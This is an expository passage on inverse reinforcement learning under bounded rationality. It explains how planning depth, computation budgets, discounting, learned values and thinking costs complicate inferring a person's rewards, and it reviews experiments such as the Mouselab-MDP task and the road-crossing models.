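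People may also fall back on a habit when thinking is hard. In Jarrett and colleagues' model of bounded rationality, the agent starts from a default policy, such as a doctor's standard guidelines, and incurs a penalty for departing from it in proportion to how much information the departure requires. The choice rule multiplies the default probability of each action by the exponential of its value divided by the weight on this penalty, which plays the role of λ. As this weight rises, choices approach the default rather than an even split.

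Suppose the person's habit is to take the far prize 20 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of −1.4. To reach 82 per cent in the easy task, the reward must add 2.9 to the log-odds. If the information cost is a little more than three times as high in the hard task, the reward adds only 0.9, the log-odds fall to −0.5, and she takes the far prize 38 per cent of the time. The diagnostic would wrongly rule out this explanation. The experimenter can detect a habit by including trials in which the two prizes are equal and require equal planning, because the habit then shows up as a preference for one of them.

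If difficulty raises both the cost and the noise, the observer can still learn the ratio c/Δr from the difficulty at which the person is indifferent. At that point Δr = ck whatever the noise level, so indifference at k = 3 gives c/Δr = 1/3 as before. The experimenter can also find how much money she must add to the far prize at each difficulty to make the person choose evenly. In the example, she would have to remove $1.50 at k = 0 and add $0.50 at k = 4. The $2 difference is the cost of four steps of planning, and she can calculate it without knowing the noise level.

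### Planning one step ahead and two

The experimenter can also keep the task the same and change how far ahead the person plans. Suppose the person looks one step ahead when she is in a hurry (h = 1) and two steps ahead when she has more time (h = 2). Suppose also that the experimenter knows this and that the rewards and noise level stay the same. Neither a single record nor the rebuilt crossing could fully distinguish the three people at the crossing, but now they all behave differently from one another.

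| The person | Entering the maze | Large prize | Takes small prize, h = 1 | Takes small prize, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not want the large prize | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| wants it, dislikes the maze | −9 | 10 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| wants it very much | 0 | 100 | 73% | under 0.1% |

Looking one step ahead, each of them compares the small prize with the unpleasantness of entering the maze. Looking two steps ahead, each also counts the large prize, discounted by a factor of 0.9. The log-odds therefore change between the two columns by 0.9 times the value of the large prize.

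The same comparison works in larger environments. The following derivation is made here, from the formulas for soft-optimal choice. A one-step planner counts only the immediate reward, so

r(s,a) = λ log π1(a|s) + v1(s),

where π1 is the planner's policy and v1(s) = λ log Σ exp(r(s,a)/λ) is the value of state s to an agent that will take one more action and then stop. The policy reveals the reward up to one unknown number per state, v1(s). A two-step planner adds the discounted value of the next state, γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v1(s'), before choosing. Comparing each action a with a fixed action a1, under both policies, gives

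λ [log(π2(a|s)/π1(a|s)) − log(π2(a1|s)/π1(a1|s))] = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a1)] v1(s').

The observer knows every term on the left. If she also knows γ and T, these are linear equations in exactly the numbers that the one-step policy does not determine. They determine v1, and therefore the reward, up to a constant if and only if the stacked differences between transition matrices have rank |S| − 1.

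Rolland and colleagues derive this same condition for an agent observed under two discount factors. The conditions match because a one-step planner behaves exactly like a full planner with a discount factor of zero. The limits are also the same, so varying the planning depth will not reveal whether the farmer likes rain.

The crossing doesn't meet the condition, because no action leads back to it. From the two policies, we can infer how much better the small prize is than entering the maze, and what the large prize is worth compared with the end of the game. We can't infer whether the person likes being at the crossing, but this doesn't affect any choice she faces there.

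The earlier two-state agent, which can stay or switch states, satisfies the condition. Suppose every action earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A one-step planner chooses each action half the time, since both actions in a state have the same reward. A two-step planner heads for state 1 with log-odds of 0.9, or 71 per cent of the time. The observer divides these log-odds by γ to find that the reward is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 2.

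If she wrongly believes that γ is 0.45, she gets a difference of 2, which fits both policies perfectly. An observer who does not know γ can recover only the product of γ and v1 from two depths. A third depth usually helps, because the change between the two-step and three-step policies depends in the same way on γ multiplied by v2 − v1, where v2 is the value of a state to a two-step planner. The first two policies already determine v2 − v1 up to a constant, so the only unknown is γ. In the two-state example, however, v2 − v1 is the same in both states, so planners at every depth from two upwards head for state 1 71 per cent of the time, and γ stays unknown.

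Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, found a similar pattern among agents that planned fully and shared one reward function but had different, unknown discount factors. They tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and checked whether any reward fitted the agents' behaviour. In a small test environment with two agents, exactly one reward, up to a constant, fitted for each pair of discount factors. That reward was often wrong, and about 40 per cent of the rewards that fitted transferred badly to new tasks.

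Yao and colleagues found that with three agents, only the true discount factors fit the agents' policies in all three environments they tested. One environment offered a choice between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. The researchers explain that each additional agent adds more equations than unknowns. They used exact policies, but with estimated ones, a wider range of discount factors would fit within the margin of error.

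Hurrying a person may also make her choices noisier. An observer who knows the noise level at each depth can correct v1 for the difference and keep the equations linear. Otherwise the equations become nonlinear, as they do when the discount factor is unknown. The observer must also know the planning depths. Treating a person who still looks two steps ahead as a one-step planner mistakes some of her future reward for immediate reward, which distorts the inferred rewards in the same way as a wrong discount factor.

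### Deadlines as changes in depth

An experimenter cannot easily observe how far ahead someone is planning, but she can set a deadline. An agent with n steps left faces the same decision as an n-step planner. We can therefore read a single run of a task with a fixed number of steps as showing a series of planning depths, and published theorems about such tasks as results about varying the depth.

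In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome and the agent starts from a known state. A soft-optimal agent takes each complete route with a probability proportional to the exponential of the route's total reward. The relative frequencies of two routes show how much their totals differ, so the observer knows the totals up to a common constant but still has to divide them among the individual steps.

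Without discounting, recovering individual rewards from the routes' total rewards depends on another rank condition. Consider a matrix in which each row represents a possible route and lists how often it uses each action in each state. The totals determine the individual rewards if the matrix's rank equals the number of state-action pairs, so the routes must vary enough for the observer to tell the steps apart.

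Kim and colleagues show when such variety is available. Suppose that, for some number n, the agent could be taking any action in any state after exactly n steps. Then a deadline of at least 2n steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If every state is reachable from every other, such an n exists exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all the loops in the environment. On the chessboard grid, where the agent must move at every step, every loop has an even length, so no deadline identifies the reward.

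If the agent can stand still in even one state, this creates a loop of length 1 and removes the problem. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to learn what mice value by watching them in a maze with cheese, traps and the scent of other mice. Their advice is that the maze should let the mouse stay where it is.

Their proof does not extend to environments with chance. If every action leads to a completely random state, a soft-optimal agent chooses every action with equal probability, even if one state is worth 10 more than all the others, because no action makes reaching that state more likely. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments in which actions have enough influence. They also allow a final reward g(s), which depends on the state the agent ends up in and which the observer must know.

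Their argument starts from the last decision, where the reward satisfies

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s').

With g at zero, this is the formula for the one-step planner. The earlier decisions then have to determine v, one number for each state. A soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, and how often it takes each one shows that action's value relative to the others. The observer can therefore pick any sequence of actions from the starting state and write that state's value as a known number plus a weighted sum of the unknown v(s). Each weight is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under that sequence. All sequences must give the same starting value, so each pair of them gives an equation in v.

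The equations determine v up to a constant if |S| sequences have linearly independent visit counts. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary when the agent can reach every state by a common time. A deadline of d + 1 steps is enough if actions are deterministic, the agent can wait at the start, and every state is at most d moves away. In a maze whose furthest square is 10 moves from the entrance, that means 11 steps, or 16 if the agent can't wait but can return to the start in loops of two and of three steps.

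These theorems assume that the agent plans all the way to the deadline. A person who never looks more than three steps ahead behaves the same way with ten steps left as with three. If her policy changes between one, two and three steps left and then stops changing, she probably looks three steps ahead, unless nothing further away would matter to a full planner either. Her policies with one, two and three steps left may already identify the reward, in which case the observer can check for this exception by working out what a full planner would do with ten steps left.

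### What the agent already knows about the future

A person who looks only one step ahead may still have an opinion about what follows. A chess player who calculates two moves ahead judges the position she reaches by experience, rather than treating it as worthless. Someone who has often walked through the maze at the crossing may remember that it ends well, and choose it in a hurry without planning.

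Let g(s) now be the value that the person has learned to assign to state s and uses wherever her planning stops. A one-step planner then chooses actions according to r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) g(s'). The derivation of the one-step and two-step policies set g to zero, and the theorem about deadlines assumed that the observer knew g.

Suppose the person at the crossing who dislikes the maze has learned exactly what lies beyond it. When she looks one step ahead, she adds the −9 for entering to the remembered prize, worth 9 after discounting, and takes the small prize 73 per cent of the time. She takes it just as often when she looks two steps ahead. An observer who assumes that g is zero concludes from this lack of change that the large prize is worth nothing to her. The observer then forecasts 73 per cent for the rebuilt crossing, but the true figure is close to 100.

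Observing more planning depths doesn't make the reward less ambiguous if g is unknown. Suppose we add any function Φ(s) of the state to g(s), and add Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') to the reward. For a one-step planner, the two terms with Φ(s') cancel, so every action in state s gains the same Φ(s). The policy is unchanged, and the value of each state rises by Φ(s). The two-step planner uses these values in place of g, so its policy is also unchanged, and the same argument applies at every greater depth. The added reward is the same potential shaping that makes the reward ambiguous in a single environment. If the observer knows nothing about what the person has learned, varying the depth still leaves one free number per state, as many as a single policy did.

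The experimenter therefore has to know g or make sure that it is zero. A game that ends after a few steps, with a stated payment for each final position, comes close to the known final reward in Cao and colleagues' theorem. A new maze in which the person has had no chance to learn what the squares are worth also comes close, although she may bring expectations from similar mazes. In both designs, repeated trials give the observer more choices from which to estimate the policies, but the person also learns from them, and after enough trials she may choose well in a hurry without looking ahead.

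## How do existing methods infer rewards and planning limits together?

Most records of behaviour don't show how the agent acts when given a map, a deadline or a second version of the maze. To infer both a reward and a planning limit from such a record, researchers include the limit in their model of the agent and search for the combination of reward and limit that makes the observed actions most probable. This probability is called the likelihood. Other combinations may fit the actions just as well, depending on what varied during the observations.

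### A cap on depth

The simplest limit is a planning depth h beyond which the agent doesn't look. Let π(a|s; r, h) be the policy of such an agent with reward r. If the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, the likelihood of the whole record is

L(r, h) = Π π(aₜ|sₜ; r, h),

where the product runs over all steps. Researchers can find the best reward for each depth and keep the depth with the highest likelihood.

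In a single environment, different planning depths can fit the agent's choices equally well, because an agent that never looks ahead could always make the same choices as one that plans, given different rewards. The assumed depth affects the best likelihood only if researchers restrict the reward, for example to a few known features, or observe the agent in other environments where its rewards are the same.

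In their 2026 paper on state-dependent foresight, Kim and colleagues describe two earlier methods that assume a fixed planning depth. Felso and Lieder (2022), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Depth of Planning*, fit one depth to each person. Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, use a single depth for everyone. Their method predicted routes at least as well with a horizon of ten steps as with an infinite one. This is weak evidence about how far ahead the travellers looked, because the two horizons may have predicted about equally well.

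Yao and colleagues instead modeled short-sightedness with a discount factor. They assumed that all agents shared the same reward, and used variation between agents to separate patience from that reward. A shared reward is a strong assumption when the agents are people.

A low discount factor also differs from a cap on how far ahead someone plans. Kim and colleagues prove that exponential discounting gives every future reward some weight, while a cap gives no weight to rewards beyond it. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 looks at most three steps ahead. They would weight a prize two steps away at 0.81 of its value and ignore one four steps away. An observer who knew the prizes' values but saw choices only about the nearer one would infer a discount factor of 0.9 and expect the person to weight the farther one at 0.66. Observing choices about prizes at several distances would reveal the cap.

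### A hidden budget

People don't think equally hard about every decision. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, let the agent draw a new computation budget m before each action. The budget comes from a distribution p(m|η), where η describes how much this agent tends to compute. The observer never sees m and averages over it:

L(r, η) = Π Σ p(m|η) π(aₜ|sₜ; r, m).

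The sum runs over the possible budgets, so the observer would normally have to run the planner once for each. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning algorithms that improve a provisional answer step by step and can stop at any time. A search that runs for 20 steps also produces the answers for all smaller budgets along the way.

Averaging over planning budgets does not by itself show whether a choice reflects a planning limit or the person's rewards. At the original crossing, let the small prize be worth 1 and entering the maze 0, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. A person who values the large prize at 100, but looks past the entrance only half the time, takes the small prize in about 37 per cent of cases. So does a person who always plans fully and values the large prize at 1.7. If the experimenter raises the large prize's value by 1, the full planner takes the small prize only 19 per cent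 of the time, while the other person's rate stays at 37 per cent because she already chooses the large prize whenever she considers it.

Jacob and colleagues use a change in planning demand to motivate their model. An agent walks to a blue star when only that one is available, and to an orange star when both are. In another maze, finding the orange star requires a harder search, and the agent goes to the blue one. The best route to each star is equally long in both mazes, so an agent that planned fully would have no reason to switch, whatever value it placed on the stars, but one with a small planning budget would.

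Their first experiment, which was less direct, used simulated agents that started at random positions in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. An agent searched to its depth limit, then valued the square it had reached as an average of the exits' rewards, with nearer exits weighted more heavily. This average plays the role of g, the value an agent assigns where its planning stops. The observer knew the formula for g, so g could not hide part of the reward.

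Five agents had depth limits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The hidden-budget model recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new positions. A soft-optimal model predicted 20 per cent, and models with a fixed depth of 0 or 20 predicted 5 and 16 per cent. These three alternatives were weak competitors, since guessing at random among the four directions would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The hidden-budget model also had an advantage because it had generated the data.

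The researchers chose the true rewards, so they could have compared the inferred rewards with them. Instead, they report the recovered planning budgets and the predicted moves, and they attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards. If this is right, the method recovered the budgets but not the rewards. However, some prediction errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random.

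Two kinds of variation could separate rewards from budgets in this maze. The agents started at different distances from the exits, and they had different budgets but, in the model, the same rewards. A deep searcher's routes then show which exits are valuable, and a shallow searcher's departures from those routes show its planning limit. As with Yao and colleagues' discount factors, this works only if the agents actually have the same rewards.

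Jacob and colleagues then tested their model on two human tasks. In the first, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out, and the budget was the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player would interpret the words. The data covered 46,994 rounds from 948 games. The second task was to predict moves in chess games between people. Across all their tasks, the hidden-budget model matched or outperformed soft-optimal models, and the inferred budgets correlated with skill and difficulty. But the goal was hardly in doubt in either human task, since speakers wanted listeners to understand them and chess players wanted to win. The correlations therefore support using the budgets to measure thinking when the goal is known, but they do not test whether the method can infer an unknown reward at the same time.

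### Search that stops and resumes

When the agent draws a new budget at every step, it also plans from scratch each time. A person may instead carry out a partial plan before planning again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model this behavior in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent explores possible future states, starting with those that seem closest to its goal, until its budget runs out. It then follows the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

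The observer wants to know the goal G, which is in effect a reward for reaching a particular outcome. Let zₜ be the agent's plan at step t. If the observer sees every state and action, and actions have predictable results, the probability of a goal given the record is

P(G|record) ∝ P(G) Σ Π P(zₜ|sₜ, zₜ₋₁, G) P(aₜ|sₜ, zₜ).

The sum runs over all sequences of plans the agent might have had. The plan zₜ usually equals zₜ₋₁, so one bad plan can explain a long series of bad moves. A soft-optimal model has to treat each of those moves as a separate random error.

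The observer can't sum over every possible plan because there are far too many. Instead, she keeps a small set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the agent's next move. She extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: driving a taxi, collecting keys to reach a gem, stacking lettered blocks into a word, and attacking computer servers. They used both optimal paths and paths their own model generated. They compared the method with two versions of Bayesian IRL, which assumes a soft-optimal agent and updates beliefs about the reward from the agent's actions. One version calculated values for randomly sampled states. The other received the agents' paths in advance and could concentrate on the states along them. The table gives the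 percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| Task (possible goals) | Interrupted search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Keys and gems (3) | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block words (5) | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Server attacks (20) | 87 | 5 | 100 |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance in two tasks, where its calculation had not converged. When the paths were known in advance, it beat interrupted search in every task by this stage, although interrupted search had led in three of the four after the first quarter. The late results therefore show that interrupted search needs much less computation, not that it is a better model of the agent.

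The interrupted-search model has a clearer advantage over Bayesian IRL when both are compared with human judgements. Eight people watched ten paths in the keys-and-gems task, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the interrupted-search model and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL. In one case the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. The observers changed their minds about its goal, and the interrupted-search model's inference changed too, while Bayesian IRL treated the return as noise. These results come from a very small pilot study and are evidence about how people interpret others.

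The method infers the agent's goal but not its planning limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the distribution of search budgets in advance, with an average of about 38 explored states per search. When agents gave up after about eight states on average, the method ranked the true goal first in 53 per cent of keys-and-gems cases, down from 73 per cent. They attributed part of the drop to these agents' more erratic behaviour. On paths from five people, the method was right 79 per cent of the time in the keys-and-gems task and 73 per cent in the block task.

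Here, the fixed budget distribution and the short list of goals separate goals from planning limits, without any variation across environments. A single path can still be informative, because an agent that walks past a key and comes back for it was probably not planning fully, whichever gem it wanted. But when a person settles for a nearby gem without searching for a better one, the path contains no such evidence of limited planning.

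### Foresight that depends on the state

Kim and colleagues let the planning depth change from moment to moment. They start from adversarial IRL, in which one neural network learns to distinguish a person's actions from simulated ones and supplies the reward. A second network learns a policy that earns this reward, and the two take turns until the simulated actions resemble the real ones. In the new method, several policies share one reward, and each adds up that reward over a different number of steps h. A further network, the router, weights the policies according to the state:

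π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) π(a|s; r, h).

As before, the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over the recorded steps. All depths have equal weight during the main training. The researchers then freeze the reward and the policies and fit the weights p(h|s) to make the person's actions as probable as possible.

They applied the method to two simulated road tasks. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of streets without being hit, and the depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, with depths between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained a separate model for each person and tested it on held-out maps or traffic scenarios. The table shows how often the model's most probable action was the one the person took.

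| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Several depths, weights fixed within an episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Several depths, weights depend on the state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

State-dependent weights clearly helped. The model with weights fixed within an episode uses the same policies and has as many parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference between the two. But plain imitation, which learns actions directly and infers neither a reward nor a depth, predicted best in both tasks. On the highway, people did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the test moments, so an observer who always predicted "do nothing" would also have scored 0.794. The new method improves on other methods that learn a reward but not on plain imitation, so the gain is narrower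 than it appears from the headline numbers.

The improvement also doesn't show that the method separated reward from depth. Kim and colleagues had no true reward for comparison, and they say they do not treat the learned reward as an identifiable true reward or use it when transition probabilities change. Their learned reward correlated with the one from standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the highway task, while rewards from repeated runs of their method correlated with each other at about 0.80 and 0.87. Allowing for limited foresight therefore changed the inferred reward only slightly more than retraining did. Either limited foresight did not distort the standard reward much, or both methods distorted the reward in the same way.

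Comparing the learned reward with the pedestrians' scoring rule would have been informative. Pedestrians earned points for progress and for finishing early, lost 100 to 1,000 points for a collision, and received a bonus that depended on their score. The comparison would have been rough, since people may care about more than points. It also would not have been entirely independent, because the training added known rewards at the end of an episode, such as a penalty of 50 for a highway crash.

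It is also unclear whether h measures how far ahead a person looks. Each policy has its own critic, a network that estimates the value of what happens after h steps, so even the shallowest policy takes the later future into account, unlike the person at the crossing who never considers the large prize. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were exact, the expected learning signal for a policy would not depend on h, so differences between the depths come from imperfect estimates during training. In the fitted highway models, the shallowest policy crashed in about 87 per cent of simulated drives and the deepest in about 78 per cent.

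With five actions, a policy supplies four independent observations per state. The reward has five unknowns per state, and the router's weights on four depths add three more, since they sum to one. This leaves four free numbers per state, compared with one when the observer knows how the agent plans. In general, there are as many free numbers per state as there are depths, provided the policies at those depths differ. In Jacob and colleagues' model, the budget distribution is the same in every state, so it adds only a few unknowns in total.

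The count treats every state separately, but the networks in the study are small and give similar states similar rewards and weights. The networks' design therefore removes much of the freedom, but it adds no evidence about people. If pedestrians wait when a car is near, they may dislike stepping out in front of cars, or they may look further ahead when a car is near and foresee a collision. Observing them in varied traffic isn't enough to tell which is true, because the weights can change with the traffic.

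A second environment with the same reward and weights would add four observations per state and no new unknowns. But the weights are included because foresight responds to circumstances, so it would be hard to justify keeping them fixed when circumstances change. An experimenter could instead change people's foresight directly, and the researchers propose time pressure as a test.

So far, the outside evidence for the inferred depths comes from questionnaires. In the pedestrian task, people whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. When the researchers controlled for task score, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. It disappeared when they fitted the router with a different, shorter procedure, though they report this correlation for only one training run.

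More impulsive drivers changed their depth more when a car was ahead, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for the score. But this change reproduced poorly, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28 between training runs. The corresponding result in the pedestrian task was not significant. The depths may well contain information about people, but they are too unstable to show that the method measures planning rather than some other habit.

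### One planner across many tasks

All these methods specify the form of the planning limit in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, instead tried to learn the whole planner from behaviour. They assume that a person plans the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks, while her rewards may differ between tasks. The two-environment theorems do the reverse, keeping the reward fixed and requiring the observer to know the planner.

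Assuming that a person uses the same planner in every task limits the possible explanations, because a quirk that explains her behaviour in one task must also fit the others. But this assumption alone doesn't identify her rewards. Any invertible rule for converting reward functions into other reward functions gives another explanation that fits equally well. A planner that receives the converted rewards, undoes the conversion and then plans as she does will reproduce her behaviour in every task. The reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is one such rule.

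Shah and colleagues therefore try two further assumptions. One is that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. She can then learn the planner from the policies the person produces for those rewards, and use it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks. The other is that the person is close to optimal. The observer then first trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent in simulated tasks, and afterwards adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting with a near-optimal planner steers the search away from one that minimises reward.

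The planner was a neural network whose layers imitate successive steps of planning, each updating the value of a square from its neighbours. The tasks were 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Simulated agents supplied 8,000 policies. These agents included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and two kinds with hyperbolic discounting. Each kind had a version with choice noise and one without. In the version of the experiment with known rewards, the observer was given the rewards for 7,000 tasks and had to infer them for the other 1,000.

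The agents were simulated, so their true rewards were known. The researchers computed the optimal behaviour for each inferred reward and measured how much true reward it earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model of the planner | Average over all 12 agents | Short-sighted agent | Short-sighted agent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| Network trained to be soft-optimal | 79.7 | 77.0 | 90.8 |
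| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| Exact full planner, no network | 71.9 | 87.5 | 83.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. For the short-sighted agent without noise, however, it did no better than using a network trained to plan optimally. An exact full planner outperformed all the networks for this agent, even though it was the wrong model, because the networks' planning errors did more harm than the mistaken assumption. For the optimal agent, the exact planner reached 98.1 per cent, while the two learned planners reached 86.9 and 88.5. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach would become practical only with better planning networks.

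They also measured how well each inferred planner and reward together predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed. For the optimal agent, the methods ranked in opposite orders on the two measures.

| Method | Moves predicted in new layouts | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact full planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

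The exact move is hard to predict in these grids because several moves are often equally good. But the method that predicted best had learned an almost worthless reward. Its planner and reward were both wrong, with errors that compensated for each other even in layouts it had not seen. Accurate prediction in new environments therefore doesn't prove that a method has separated the reward from the planner. The same caution applies to the road tasks, where there was no true reward to compare with the learned one.

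In the version with known rewards, the tasks must also vary in planning demand. If the best prize in these tasks were always one step away, a person who looks one step ahead and a person who plans fully would behave the same way. The observer would learn a planner that fits both, which would not help her interpret a person who ignores a distant prize in another task.

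## How can the cost of thinking be measured separately from rewards?

Shah and colleagues gave their observer some tasks with known rewards, from which it learned how simulated agents planned. An experimenter can do something similar with people by paying them stated amounts of money, so that the main unknown is the cost of thinking. That cost can then be used to interpret choices whose rewards are unknown. For example, the person who took the far prize 38 per cent of the time when it required four steps of planning had log-odds of −0.5. With β at 1 per dollar, this means Δr = −0.5 + 4c. If c was measured at $0.50 in another task, the far prize is worth $1.50 more to her than the near one, and the experimenter can work this out without giving her a map.

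This works only if the first task measures the cost accurately and the cost is the same in the second.

### Clicks as a record of planning

Most choices show only the result of planning. In the Mouselab-MDP task, participants have to click to get the information they plan with, so the experimenter can see what they considered. They guide a spider through a web in three steps and collect a gain or loss at each location. The amounts are hidden, but before the spider moves, participants can reveal any of them for one game dollar each. In the standard version, the possible amounts are −4, −2, 2 or 4 at the first location, −8, −4, 4 or 8 at the second, and −48, −24, 24 or 48 at the last.

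Looking at the last locations first makes sense because those clicks are worth the most. Before any clicks, every route is worth 0 game dollars on average. Half the time, a last location holds a gain, which averages 36. The participant can then go there, and otherwise she can take another route, still worth 0 on average, so the click is worth 18. A click on a second location is worth 3, and one on a first location 1.5. Yet some people look mainly at the nearest amounts, and others don't click at all.

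*Measuring the costs of planning* (Felso, Jain and Lieder, 2020) suggests that people neglect distant consequences because looking further ahead takes more effort, and uses Bayesian IRL to estimate this cost for each person. *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People’s Subjective Planning Costs* (Felso, 2024) describes the cost of a click as a weighted sum of five components. The last column of the table shows how well the method recovered each weight from simulated clicks, measured by the correlation between true and estimated values.

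| Component | What it adds to the cost of a click | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | an amount for each step between the start and the location | 0.77 |
| Effort | the same amount for every click | 0.54 |
| Distance | an amount for moving the cursor further | 0.88 |
| Non-forward search | an amount for skipping the location before it | 0.69 |
| Non-backward search | an amount for looking before checking what comes after it | 0.71 |

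The depth weight differs slightly from c, the planning cost per step. The cost of inspecting a whole route of k locations is k times the effort weight plus k(k + 1)/2 times the depth weight. With only an effort cost, the total is proportional to k, as in the simplest model of the two prizes, but adding a depth cost makes the total rise faster.

The model assumes that people choose clicks by the soft-optimal rule, with noise level λ. The value of a click is the expected improvement in the route minus the cost, calculated as if planning would stop after that click. Felso considered six possible values for each weight and four for the noise, which gives 31,104 combinations, and calculated the probability of a person's clicks under each one. Felso gave every combination the same prior probability, so the best estimate was the one with the highest likelihood. Felso used only the last 20 of 40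 rounds, because the model assumes that participants have learned the possible payoffs.

The model with all five costs fitted the 122 participants best as a group, but when Felso allowed different models for different people, it was the best model for almost none of them. A model with only the effort cost was best for about 16 per cent, and one with only the cursor cost was best for about 19 per cent, so the task may partly measure reluctance to move a mouse.

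A depth cost alone does not explain why a person would look only at nearby amounts. The model also needs noise or other costs to produce that pattern. If the depth weight is above about 6, the first click on a last location is no longer worth making, but neither is a click on a first location, so with little noise the person should stop planning altogether.

Paying people does not completely determine their rewards either. Participants earned one cent for every five game dollars, so even the largest gain was worth less than ten cents. Someone who cares half as much about the money would appear to have twice the planning cost. Felso also added impatience and risk aversion to the model, which improved the statistical fit, but the new model did not reproduce how people clicked.

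### Recovering an imposed cost

To check the estimates against a known change, Felso made 335 people wait after each click. The wait was a fixed 2, 5 or 10 seconds, plus 0, 2, 5 or 10 seconds for each step between the start and the location they clicked. Someone with a fixed wait of 2 seconds and an extra 5 per step waited 7 seconds after clicking a location one step from the start, and 17 seconds after clicking one of the farthest locations, three steps away. Everyone also played 15 rounds without waits, to measure their existing costs.

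Adding the waits reduced the share of clicks on last locations from 75 to 57 per cent, and people with longer waits per step made fewer such clicks. It also reduced the average number of clicks per round from 3.6 to 1.7, but the length of the fixed wait made no significant difference to this number. The average estimated depth weight rose from 1.07 without waits to 1.61 with them.

The results were much weaker for individuals. Together, the estimated weights and noise levels accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in the imposed depth cost and none in the imposed effort cost. When Felso predicted the depth cost for people left out of the fit, the typical error was 3.97 on a scale from 0 to 10. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 3.8 if the groups were equal in size.

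The method did better at sorting people into two groups. It classified the imposed depth cost as high or low with a balanced accuracy of 70 per cent, and the effort cost with 51 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so Felso's description of the first result as reliable recovery for around 70 per cent of people makes it sound better than it is.

The method may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because the experimenter knew how many seconds each person waited but not how much the wait bothered them, which varies from person to person. However, waiting is different from thinking. The experiment shows that the method can detect a cost of looking further ahead, but not that the cost people bring to the task is mental.

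### Bounding the cost by changing the stakes

Felso had to assume a form for the cost of thinking. Economists have a method that avoids this, but it requires tasks in which the experimenter knows the right answer and what it pays. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that otherwise choices alone don't separate what people want from what they perceive. Someone who buys the worse of two products may prefer it or may not have noticed the difference.

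Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask which patterns of mistakes fit a person who attends only when the benefit exceeds the cost, whatever form the cost takes. Suppose a participant sees a screen of red and blue balls and earns money for saying which colour is more common. The two colours are equally likely to be the right answer. She is right 70 per cent of the time when a correct answer pays $1 and 90 per cent when it pays $3, on equally difficult screens.

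At $1, being right 90 per cent of the time instead of 70 would have earned her another $0.20 on average. She didn't make the effort, so the extra attention must cost her at least $0.20. At $3, the same improvement earned her another $0.60 on average and she did make the effort, so the attention costs at most $0.60. A third stake narrows the range. If she is right 80 per cent of the time at $2, going from 70 to 80 per cent costs between $0.10 and $0.20, and going from 80 to 90 costs between $0.20 and $0.30, so the total cost is between $0.30 and $0.50.

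A cost of attention can explain her answers only if they meet two conditions. First, she must make the best use of what she has noticed. If she were right only 40 per cent of the time, she could earn more by always giving the opposite answer. Second, swapping her levels of attention between tasks must not increase her total expected earnings. Suppose she were right 90 per cent of the time at $1 and 70 per cent at $3. She would earn $3.00 on average from one screen of each kind. Swapping the two levels would earn her $3.40 for the same total effort, so no attention cost could explain her behaviour.

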